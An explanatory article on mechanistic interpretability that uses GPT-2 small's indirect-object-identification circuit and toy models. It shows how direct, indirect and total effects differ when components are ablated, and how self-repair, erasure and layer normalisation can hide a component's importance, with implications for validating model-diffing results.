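# Direct and total effects of masked model components, and how the choice of ablation changes what is seen

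## How model components are compared and ablated

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. In a transformer language model, these parts are mainly attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones, and MLP layers, which transform the information at each position separately. To learn whether a part matters, researchers ablate it by replacing its output with another value while the model runs. They let the rest of the computation continue and compare the new prediction with the original. A large change suggests that the model was using the part, but a small change is harder to interpret, as experiments on GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019, show.

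The experiments use the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced most of this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Three of the 26, called name movers, perform the last step by attending from the end of the prompt to "Mary" and copying that name towards the output.

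In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) set the outputs of all three components to zero together and measured the margin by which the model scores the right name above the wrong one. Using four random samples of 96 prompts each, they found that the margin fell by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, although removing all three ought to ruin the answer.

### The heads behind the answer

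One can solve the task by finding the names in the sentence, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues matched groups of heads to these steps. They write head 6 of layer 9 as 9.6, numbering both layers and heads from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role in the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
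| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 3.0, and more loosely 0.10 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | Two clear cases, and more loosely 5.8 and 5.9 | Produce the same signal by way of the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
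| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and write against them |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until the name movers are gone |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John. These four heads mainly pass on the position where the repeated name first appeared and, to a lesser degree, which name it was. When Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from a prompt in which Mary is the giver, the margin fell from 3.55 to -3.16, and the name movers copied "John" instead.

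There is also good evidence that the name movers copy names. On average, they place 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. To test copying in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name, and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for the name movers and less than 20% of the time for an average head. The two negative name movers attend to names in the same way but lower their scores. Wang and colleagues guess that the model learns these heads because they hedge the prediction, which limits the loss when the model is wrong.

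The account makes a prediction about behaviour too. If the model depends on spotting the repeated name, then repeating both names should confuse it. With a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the margin fell to 1.23 and the model preferred "John" 23% of the time. An extra sentence about John, by contrast, left the model almost always right. (Wang and colleagues concede that anyone could have thought of this trick without a map of the heads.)

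Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They knocked out all three name movers to check whether they had missed any others, and the margin fell by only 5% because other heads had begun to write the name. Of the eight heads they labelled as backups, four closely resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two favour the subject. They counted a head as a backup if it was outside the other groups and its influence after the knockout exceeded 2%, a threshold they chose by judgement.

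Their 5% and the 11% implied by Gong and colleagues' figures measure slightly different things. The earlier experiment used fifteen sentence templates and replaced each head's output with an average, while the later one used a single template in its main runs and replaced the output with zero. Both found the same oddity, though. IOI remains a common test case, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the correct answer is a single token, which is easy to score, and because new findings can be checked against earlier work on the circuit.

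### From components to logits

To see why 0.28 is strange, one needs to know how much the name movers put in, and a transformer's architecture makes that calculation possible. At each position in the text the model keeps a long vector, the residual stream. It begins as an embedding of the token and its position. Every attention head and every MLP layer then takes the current vector as input and adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll the layers into a plain sum, which in simplified notation is

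$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_c o_c$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding and $o_c$ is the output of component $c$. Nothing in this sum overwrites anything else. A later component can cancel an earlier one only by adding its opposite.

At the end of the prompt, the model multiplies the vector $x_{\text{final}}$ by the unembedding matrix to get logits, one raw score for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. The matrix holds one direction per token, and the further the vector points along the direction for "Mary", the higher the logit for "Mary". A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

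The usual measure for IOI is the logit difference, Mary's logit minus John's, which is the margin in the figures above. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so a margin of 2.57 means that "Mary" is about thirteen times as probable as "John", and a margin of 2.29 means that it is about ten times as probable. Raising both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged, so a head that only makes names likelier than other words has no effect on it. This suits a question about choosing between two names, but it also means that an ablation could disrupt the model's other predictions without changing the margin. Across 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56, with "Mary" above "John" 99.3% of the time, but the correct name received only 49% of the probability on average.

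Between the residual stream and the unembedding stands one complication, the final layer normalisation. It centres the vector and divides it by a measure of its own size, then applies learned weights. If $u$ is the direction for "Mary" minus the direction for "John", with the centring and the learned weights already worked in, the logit difference becomes

$$\text{logit difference} = \frac{1}{s}\Big(u\cdot x_0 + \sum_c u\cdot o_c\Big) + b$$

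where $s$ is the size by which the normalisation divides and $b$ is a small constant for the pair of names. For a single run of the model $s$ is just a number, so each component has a definite share of the margin, $u\cdot o_c/s$. Across two runs $s$ need not stay put, because it depends on the whole vector. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) has a neat case from Pythia-160M, another small model. Zeroing a head in the last attention layer could raise the logit difference even where that head had been writing towards the right answer, and only the normalisation was in a position to respond.

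### What an ablation changes

In an ablation experiment, the researcher runs the model twice on the same prompt. In the first run, she records the logits. In the second, she replaces the chosen component's output with zero, its average over many prompts, or its output on another prompt. Earlier layers are unaffected, but every later layer computes its output from a changed residual stream, and the final logits reflect all of these changes.

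Ablating a component removes its own term from the sum and may also change the terms of later components, because their inputs have changed. Gong and colleagues calculated the heads' shares of the margin in both runs, which shows how much each group's share changed. The row for everything else, which covers the embeddings, the MLP layers and the constants, is found by subtraction.

| Share of the margin | Intact | Name movers at zero | Change |
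|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | -2.52 |
| Eight backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | -0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | +0.26 | +0.22 | -0.04 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | -0.28 |

The name movers supply 2.52 of the 2.57 margin between the two names. If the other terms had not changed, ablating the name movers would have left a margin of about 0.05, making the two names almost equally likely. But the other heads compensated for nearly nine tenths of the lost margin.

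Gong and colleagues credit the eight backup heads with compensating for the knockout, and these heads did roughly triple their share. But by the same paper's figures, the combined contribution of the other 133 heads changed just as much, from opposing "Mary" to favouring her, so the backups account for about half of the compensation. The other 133 include the two negative name movers, and Wang and colleagues had already found that both pushed less against the right answer after the knockout, with head 10.7 even turning positive. The backups are still important, since ablating them together with the name movers did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

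### Model diffing and the flagged component

GPT-2 small is convenient for studying this problem because its heads already have names. The problem matters more in a model that nobody has mapped, often one that has just been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a narrower set of data, and can change more than its designers intended. Model diffing compares the model's internals before and after. Barez and colleagues define it as a search for differences in features (internal representations of concepts) or circuits (sets of connected parts that together produce a behaviour). *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens the practice to version control in software, where a reviewer reads only the changes to a program. Testing the outputs alone is often not enough. *Diff Mining* (2026) points out that when a change is subtle and appears only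 in certain contexts, the tester must first find those contexts, which may be rare or ones she never considered.

Researchers can compare a fine-tuned model with the original by subtracting one model's weights from the other's to see which heads or layers changed. They can also compare activations, the values that components output when both models process the same text, or learned features. A crosscoder, for instance, is a small network that learns a single dictionary of directions from both models' activations, with a separate version of each entry for each model. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), an entry counts as exclusive to one model if its vector is long in that model and short in the other. Each method produces a list of heads, layers or directions that fine-tuning seems to have changed.

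Some features flagged as exclusive to one model reflect real differences. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) studied ten models fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity, such as belief in a false fact, and found directions that causally drove the new behaviour. Other flagged features are artifacts of the method. Barez and colleagues warn that one common way of training crosscoders can make an old feature look new, and that fine-tuning can rotate an old feature's direction so that it looks new. They conclude that a supposedly exclusive feature is a hypothesis that needs further validation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds a test on a toy model whose shared and exclusive factors are known in advance. A density gap like those seen in crosscoder comparisons appeared with 1,024 dictionary entries for 700 factors and disappeared with 4,096 entries for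 450, so at least part of the apparent difference between models could come from training the dictionary.

The obvious way to validate it is to ablate the flagged component in the fine-tuned model and see whether the new behaviour weakens. If it does, the flag has support. If ablating the component changes nothing, is the flag a false positive, or is the component masked, doing real work that later parts of the model make up for once it is gone? (The test prompts may also have failed to call on the component at all, but that is a separate problem, and more varied prompts are the remedy.)

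Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 in GPT-2 small supply almost the whole margin, but zeroing them reduces it by only a ninth. If a comparison had flagged these heads, a researcher who knew nothing about IOI would reasonably but wrongly dismiss them as minor after seeing that result. However, a weak ablation result doesn't show that a flagged component is a hidden name mover, since ablating a component that does nothing also has little effect.

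## Direct, indirect and total effect

To tell a masked component from an idle one, a researcher has to measure what the component outputs separately from how the rest of the model responds when the component is ablated. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define these quantities by treating a language model as a causal model, in which each component's output is a variable the researcher can set.

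### Three comparisons with the intact run

A component's output reaches both the final sum in the residual stream and the inputs of later components, and a researcher can change either one alone. Let $Y(w, r)$ be the logit difference when the component adds $w$ to the final sum while later components receive $r$ from it. In the intact run, both slots hold the component's normal output $o$. Putting a replacement $o'$ into both slots, or into only one of them, gives the three effects:

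$$\text{total effect} = Y(o, o) - Y(o', o')$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(o, o) - Y(o', o)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(o, o) - Y(o, o')$$

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. To measure the direct effect, we keep later components at their intact values. To measure the indirect effect, we let later components respond to the replacement but keep the ablated component's original output in the final sum. A positive value means that the component helped.

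McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a helpful component has a negative effect in their formulas. Their formula for the indirect effect also takes the other components' values from a full run on another prompt, which would include changes unrelated to the ablated component. In the text, however, they describe using the values that result from the ablation.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect if the final normalisation keeps dividing by its intact value $s$. The logit difference is then a plain sum, $Y(w, r) = u\cdot w/s + g(r)$, where $u$ is the direction for the right name minus the wrong one and $g(r)$ collects everything that the rest of the model contributes. Subtracting the ablated run from the intact one gives

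$$\text{total effect} = \underbrace{\frac{u\cdot(o - o')}{s}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{g(o) - g(o')}_{\text{indirect}}$$

In a real ablation, $s$ usually shifts a little, so the equation holds only approximately. It also fails if the researcher measures a probability or the model's loss, because neither is a sum of contributions.

### Two ways to obtain a direct effect

The researcher computes the first term of that equation by projecting the component's output onto the answer's direction in the unembedding matrix and dividing by $s$. If the replacement is zero, the direct effect is the component's share of the margin, $u\cdot o/s$, so one intact run is enough to compute every component's direct effect.

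A replacement output taken from another prompt, the donor, may also write towards the answer, and the researcher must subtract that amount. If a head writes 2.0 towards the answer on the original prompt and would write 0.3 on the donor prompt, its direct effect is 1.7. McGrath and colleagues used fifteen donors for each prompt and found that the replacements wrote roughly nothing towards the answer on average, although single donors varied a good deal. The plain projection is therefore a fair approximation when the effect is averaged over enough donors.

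Some researchers measure a single token's logit instead of the difference between two. McGrath and colleagues use the model's highest-ranked token, and they first subtract the mean of all the logits. Otherwise, a component that raised every logit equally would seem to favour that token, even though it left the probabilities unchanged.

The other way to obtain a direct effect is to run the model normally and swap the component's output only at the end, when the change can't affect any later component. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) studies attention heads that turn one item of a sequence into the next, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". Its appendix gives a procedure for each effect.

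| Effect | When the head writes | At the end of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Leave its output alone | Subtract its output and add the replacement |
| Indirect | Put in the replacement | Subtract the replacement and add the original output |
| Total | Put in the replacement | Change nothing |

(The paper's main text describes the direct procedure in the words that the appendix uses for the indirect one. The appendix has it the right way round.)

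For logits, the projection and the swap agree as long as $s$ stays fixed. But the swap happens in the residual stream, before the final normalisation, so the model recalculates $s$ from the edited vector unless the researcher freezes the old value. Unlike the projection, the swap works just as easily for outcomes other than logits. Gould and colleagues needed it for the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

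They ablated the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B on 128 random passages from the model's training data. Wherever the loss rose, they sorted the prediction by type, such as continuing a sequence, completing an acronym or copying an earlier token. The table gives the share of the increase in loss that came from predictions that continue a sequence.

| Effect | Replacement: the head's average output | Replacement: its output on random other text |
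|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38% | 33% |
| Indirect | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Total | 27% | 30% |

Gould and colleagues take this as some evidence that the head continues sequences mostly by writing the next item itself, with little help from later components. The figures fit that reading, but each is a share of the damage measured under its own procedure. They show that the head's indirect effect mostly contributes to other predictions, but not how large that effect is.

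### Components that work through others

Many components contribute almost nothing directly to the answer but still strongly affect it. McGrath and colleagues ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. Layers near the start had large total effects and almost no direct effect. The effects of very late layers were almost entirely direct, because few components come after them.

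Some components cannot have a direct effect. The logits for the next token depend on the residual stream at the last position in the prompt, so anything written at an earlier position has to pass through a later attention head to reach them. The previous-token heads in GPT-2 small, for instance, write at the position of the word after the first "John". Their output can still be projected onto "Mary", but the result would not be a direct effect on the model's answer.

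A head at the last position may also affect the output through other heads, as the S-inhibition heads do when they steer the name movers away from "John". Ranking heads by direct effect would badly undervalue such heads, and McGrath and colleagues warn that reading a layer only through its projection assumes that only its direct effect matters.

### When the input is the cause

The terms "direct effect" and "indirect effect" come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, where the cause is a change such as giving up smoking rather than the masking of a model component. The indirect effect is the part of the result that occurs through an intermediate variable, the mediator. If giving up smoking lowers the risk of a heart attack, and blood pressure is the mediator, the direct effect is the benefit that would remain if blood pressure had stayed as it was. Robins and Greenland formalised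 this quantity in 1992 as the "pure direct effect". According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl later adopted the definition but called it the "natural direct effect".

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin, which in turn affects the disease. To find the drug's natural indirect effect through aspirin, one would withhold the drug from a patient but give her as much aspirin as she would have taken with it. If $x^*$ is the reference condition (no drug), $x$ the changed one and $Z$ the mediator, the effect is

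$$\text{natural indirect effect} = Y\big(x^*, Z(x)\big) - Y\big(x^*, Z(x^*)\big)$$

where $Y$ now depends on the condition and on the mediator's value.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this framework to language models. The cause is an edit to the prompt, and the mediators are neurons and attention heads. In one example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to about 13.1. The total effect of the edit is the proportional increase, 92.6. To find the indirect effect through one neuron, they keep "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes for "man".

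If we treat the neuron as the cause, the same experiment is an ablation with the "man" prompt as donor, and the result is the neuron's total effect. Both descriptions are correct, but the cause is different in each.

| Experiment | With the component as cause | With the input as cause |
|---|---|---|
| Give the component its value from the other prompt and let the rest respond | Total effect of the component | Indirect effect of the input through the component |
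| Make the same replacement only at the end of the model | Direct effect of the component | Effect of the input along one path, from the component straight to the output |
| Change the prompt but hold the component at its old value | None | Direct effect of the input |
| Change the prompt and let everything respond | None | Total effect of the input |

The signs also differ. Pearl subtracts the reference value from the changed value. If the intact prompt is the reference, a component's total effect, computed as intact minus ablated, is therefore the negative of Pearl's natural indirect effect.

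"Natural indirect effect" has two meanings. Pearl's definition leaves everything outside the mediator in the reference condition. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, follow another convention, which leaves it in the changed condition and calls Pearl's quantity the "pure indirect effect". The two quantities can differ when a component's influence depends on what the rest of the model is processing, and the paper calls this difference an interaction term. The safest way to tell which meaning applies is to check which prompt the rest of the model runs on, which in an ablation is the intact prompt.

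The translation also requires a replacement value that some prompt produces. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that a head's average output over many prompts generally isn't its output on any one of them, so no change of input would produce it. The same is usually true of zero. Such ablations still have a total effect, but no edit to the prompt has a matching indirect effect.

Pearl notes that measuring a natural direct effect would require testing the same patient with and without treatment, which is rarely possible. But a neural network can process the same prompt any number of times, so Vig and colleagues could observe both outcomes instead of estimating one from other cases.

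### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues expected an ablation to do at least as much damage as the projection implied, because removing a layer takes away what it writes and may also break the layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers they found less damage than that. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn the shortfall into a measure:

$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct effect lost} - \text{total effect}$$

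In their example, an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2 because later computation makes up the remaining 0.3. (They write changes as ablated minus intact, so they calculate -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3.) Zeroing the three name movers in GPT-2 small together removes a direct effect of 2.52 and has a total effect of 0.28, so self-repair is 2.24. If $s$ is fixed, self-repair is the indirect effect with its sign reversed.

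For a component that helps, self-repair between zero and the direct effect means that later components partly compensate for its removal. If self-repair exceeds the direct effect, the model does better without the component, which Rushing and Nanda observed on some individual tokens. Negative self-repair, which they call downstream breakage, means that the ablation lowers the right answer's logit by more than the component's direct effect. Early layers with large total effects fall into this group. For a component that writes against the right answer, the signs are reversed. If it writes -0.5 and removing it raises the logit by only 0.2, its total effect is -0.2 and its self-repair is -0.3, even though later components have offset part of the change.

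Self-repair is a net figure, so changes in individual components can cancel. Rushing and Nanda break it down into changes in the direct contributions of each later attention head and MLP layer, plus a remainder that they assign to the final normalisation. If ablating a head lowers one later head's contribution by 0.5, because that head has lost its input, and raises another's by 0.5, the total effect equals the direct effect and self-repair is zero, even though two later components have changed their behaviour.

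Percentages are a poor measure of self-repair when the direct effect is small. A head with a direct effect of 0.01 and a total effect of -0.09 has a self-repair of 0.10, or 1,000%, which may be only noise. Rushing and Nanda avoid much of this problem by looking at the 2% of tokens on which each head has its largest direct effect. When they give fractions, they limit them to between 0 and 100% and advise treating the result as a rough indication.

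A more serious limitation is that the formula detects only repair of direct effects. An early head might supply a signal to the name movers, and a second head might supply the same signal once the first is removed. The early head's direct and total effects would then both be close to zero, so the formula would detect no self-repair, and these two measurements would not distinguish the head from one that does nothing. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether later layers replace missing intermediate signals as well as missing contributions to the logits.

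### A toy model

A model with two components is enough to show how the numbers fit together. Head H writes 2 to the answer's logit in the intact run. One later component, B, reads H and adds its own output to the same logit, and there is no normalisation. B follows one of two rules:

- **Version L:** B writes $1 - 0.9H$.
- **Version S:** B writes $\max(0,\; 1.8 - 1.2H)$.

The table works out each effect for a replacement of zero.

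| | Version L | Version S |
|---|---|---|
| B's output when H is 2 | 1 - 1.8 = -0.8 | max(0, -0.6) = 0 |
| B's output when H is 0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Logit in the intact run | 2 - 0.8 = 1.2 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Logit with H at 0 throughout | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1.8 = 1.8 |
| Logit with H at 0 only in the final sum | 0 - 0.8 = -0.8 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Logit with H at 0 only in B's input | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1.8 = 3.8 |
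| Total effect of H | 1.2 - 1 = 0.2 | 2 - 1.8 = 0.2 |
| Direct effect of H | 1.2 - (-0.8) = 2 | 2 - 0 = 2 |
| Indirect effect of H | 1.2 - 3 = -1.8 | 2 - 3.8 = -1.8 |
| Self-repair | 2 - 0.2 = 1.8 | 2 - 0.2 = 1.8 |

H is a masked component in both versions, with a large direct effect and a total effect only a tenth as big. McGrath and colleagues, who use a similar pair of toy models, call the one like version L "erasure" and reserve "self-repair" for the one like version S. Rushing and Nanda's formula counts both as self-repair. It gives 1.8 for both versions when H is set to zero, even though B already works against H in the intact run of version L and writes nothing in version S until H weakens.

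## Why a large direct effect can leave a small total effect

Removing H from the toy model has a total effect of only 0.2 in either version. Component B makes up the other 1.8, in version L by no longer writing against the answer and in version S by starting to write for it. Researchers have found signs of both in real models, where the final normalisation also makes up some of the loss without any component changing its output.

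### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues came across compensation while trying to automate ablation studies. For the factual prompts, they used a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They projected every layer's output onto the model's highest-ranked token before and after ablating each layer, to see which later layers' direct effects had changed and by how much.

"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) reports that removing attention layer 18 on one prompt made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath et al. named the effect after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one, though they acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, since sometimes only one layer compensates and the output still suffers. Many of the later MLP layers had been lowering the top token's logit, and they lowered it less once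 the attention layer was gone.

For every prompt, McGrath and colleagues compared the summed changes in later layers with the ablated layer's direct effect. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. The relationship was tightest for attention layer 23, where a straight line accounted for 92% of the variance. Attention layers supplied much of the compensation for early ablations, but at layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLP layers erasing less of the logit than usual, rather than from a replacement layer taking over.

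The study also weakened an early explanation of why backups exist. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But the Chinchilla model compensated even though it was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would reward robustness in the same way, but they did not test this.

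### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing an entire attention layer is a drastic change because it removes many heads at once. Rushing and Nanda suspected that smaller ablations might give cleaner results. For each head in Pythia-1B, they measured the direct effect on the correct next token, using a million tokens of The Pile, the model's training data. Then they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the total effect. They repeated the experiment on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B.

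For many late heads in all of these models, later components on average repaired part of the damage from ablating the head, but the amount of repair varied greatly from one token to the next. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads showed clear repair on average, with wide scatter. Another, head 14 of layer 20, often had a substantial direct effect, but the size of that effect on a given token was a poor guide to what ablation would do. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to follow simple rules or have a single explanation.

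They think the search for circuits can still work despite this, because a few components matter far more than the rest, and an ablation can underestimate those by a large fraction and still rank them at the top. But borderline components may be wrongly included or excluded. The argument is also less reassuring in model diffing, where the researcher may have only one flagged component to judge and no long list to compare it with.

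### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues' backup name movers are the best-known example of heads that contribute more when others are removed. Rushing and Nanda suggest that their iterative inference hypothesis may explain such heads. Under this hypothesis, each layer slightly improves the partial answer in the residual stream. Several heads can copy a name, and the first to detect that one is needed does so. Its output also signals to later heads that the name has been copied. If a researcher removes that head, the residual stream still shows that a name is needed, and a later head responds by copying it.

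The backups would then be ordinary name movers that usually run after other heads have already copied the name. Consistent with this, the backup heads sometimes copy names on general text without any ablation. They also copy names in the IOI task if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. In GPT-2 Medium, Rushing and Nanda found a head whose direct effect fell when they added its own output, multiplied by three, to its input. The more of its output they added, the more the effect fell, as would be expected if the head writes less when its output is already in the residual stream.

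Other heads did the opposite and wrote more strongly when they received their own output. Rushing and Nanda also report informally that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to have backups. They call the hypothesis speculative, and it may apply only to jobs that many heads can do.

### Erasing less when there is less to erase

In version L, B suppresses the answer less when H weakens. Rushing and Nanda call this kind of response anti-erasure, and they traced it to individual neurons in the MLP layers.

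One experiment in Pythia-160M ablated a head just before the last MLP layer and examined the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired the most. For each token, the neuron responsible for the largest part of the repair had usually lowered the correct token's logit on the intact run, and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always raised that logit, so this erasure by individual neurons was not visible in its total output.

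A few neurons can account for much of the repair on a given token. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, but after one head was ablated, the most helpful neuron in the last layer restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens tested. The most helpful neurons varied between tokens. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Roughly 40% of the last layer's neurons also shifted by small amounts that partly cancelled out. Switching off the same few neurons every time would therefore not generally remove the repair.

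Attention heads can erase too. One example is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied in *Copy Suppression* (2023). *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) summarises their result: the head suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. In the IOI task, the name movers make "Mary" the leading prediction, and 10.7 attends to "Mary" in the prompt and lowers its logit. Without the name movers, the prediction is weaker, so 10.7 suppresses it less.

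The weights of GPT-2 small are consistent with this account. A head uses its query weights to compute a query from the residual stream at the current position, and this query helps determine which earlier positions the head attends to. Ahmad and colleagues compared the name movers' output weights with the query weights of ten later heads. Heads with a closer match tended to respond more strongly when they weakened the name movers, with a rank correlation of 0.82. They found no such relationship for the heads' key weights, which produce the vectors that queries are compared with, or for their value weights, which determine what a head copies from the positions it attends to. The name movers thus seem to affect later heads mainly by changing where those heads attend.

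### Rescaling by the final normalisation

If an ablation makes the residual stream smaller, the final normalisation divides by a smaller $s$, and whatever is still in the stream counts for more. Rushing and Nanda work this out for the simplest case, a head with no later component to respond to it. The ablation takes the head's direct effect out of the logit, and the new size $s'$ rescales the rest:

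$$\text{logit after ablation} = \frac{s}{s'}\,(\text{logit} - \text{direct effect})$$

Subtracting this from the intact logit gives the total effect:

$$\text{total effect} = \frac{s}{s'}\cdot\text{direct effect} - \Big(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\Big)\cdot\text{logit}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head has a direct effect of 1, and the ratio $s/s'$ is 1.02. The total effect is then 1.02 - 0.2 = 0.82, so a 2% change in size offsets almost a fifth of the loss. If the direct effect is only 0.1, the total effect is about -0.1, and removing the head raises the logit. This explains how zeroing a helpful head in the last layer of Pythia-160M could raise the right answer's score.

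Rushing and Nanda also suggest why the residual stream tends to shrink. When a head strongly predicts a token, other components probably do too, so their outputs point in similar directions. Removing one of these outputs shortens their sum, and an unrelated replacement is unlikely to lengthen it again. For one late head in Pythia-160M, the residual stream shrank on about nine in ten of the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest.

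They estimate that the normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They sometimes describe this as 30% of self-repair, but the calculation divides by the direct effect. Because they cap each token's share at 100%, the average could come from 30% repair on every token, or from complete repair on 30% of tokens and none on the others.

The same formula applies to the margin between two answers, where normalisation can only multiply the margin from the other components. If no later head had changed its output, zeroing the three name movers in GPT-2 small would have left a margin of about 0.05, and rescaling that would have restored almost nothing. So nearly all of the repair in that experiment must come from changes in the outputs of later components.

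### Weakening a component by degrees

Most of this evidence compares an intact model with one that has lost a component. Those two measurements cannot show whether a later component responds to even a small loss or only after the loss passes some threshold. The toy model shows what measuring partial losses would add.

| H writes | B, version L | Logit, version L | B, version S | Logit, version S |
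|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (intact) | -0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.8 | -0.62 | 1.18 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | -0.35 | 1.15 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

When H weakens by a tenth, version L loses only 0.02 because B responds immediately, while version S loses the full 0.2. Version S even does worse with H at 1.5 than without H, because B has not begun to write at that level.

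Ahmad and colleagues ran graded experiments of this kind on real models. Their task is to say whether a statement is true or false, and each statement has a partner with the opposite answer that differs only in the fact it asserts. If a component's activation is $a$ on one prompt and $a^*$ on its partner, they set it to

$$\frac{a + a^*}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a^*}{2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. A dose of +1 leaves the component intact, and a dose of -1 gives it the partner's value. At 0 it sits halfway between them and carries no information about which answer is right. If the two activations are 5 and 1, for example, a dose of +½ sets the component to 4. Ordinary ablations have doses too, but the researcher doesn't choose them. Setting this component to zero would be a dose of -1.5.

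They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that account for much of the decision. Giving the core its partner's value removed 53% to 57% of the margin between the right and wrong answers.

They then looked for later units that might respond, using the weights alone to pick units whose outputs promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". Of these, 81 came after the core. Two thirds were single MLP neurons, and most of the others were parts of attention heads.

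To measure a unit's contribution, Ahmad and colleagues held the core at a chosen dose and ran the model twice. In one run, the unit worked normally. In the other, it received the value it would take on the partner prompt, with the core at the same dose there. The difference in margin is the unit's total effect at that dose. They repeated this at several doses and fitted a straight line:

$$\text{contribution} = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

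Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no information about the answer, and $\gamma$ measures how much its contribution depends on the core. If $\gamma$ is positive, the unit passes on the core's signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a relay. If $\gamma$ is negative, the unit contributes more to the right answer as the core gets weaker, and they call it a counterweight.

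One neuron in Qwen's layer 27 changes the right answer's margin by roughly $-1.79 - 1.16\lambda$ at a core dose of $\lambda$. It lowers the margin by nearly 3 with the core intact, by 1.79 according to the line at a dose of 0, and by about 0.5 as measured at -1. In an ordinary ablation, this shrinking reduction would look like self-repair, although the neuron lowers the margin throughout. Only about two fifths of the reduction in the intact model depends on the core, which is also the typical share among the units for which it could be calculated.

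Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope that reliably differed from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and -1, then tested it on new measurements at +½ and -½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance in those measurements, depending on the model, and typically missed by 9% of the unit's range. Ahmad and colleagues do not claim that the lines apply beyond -1, where the responses levelled off.

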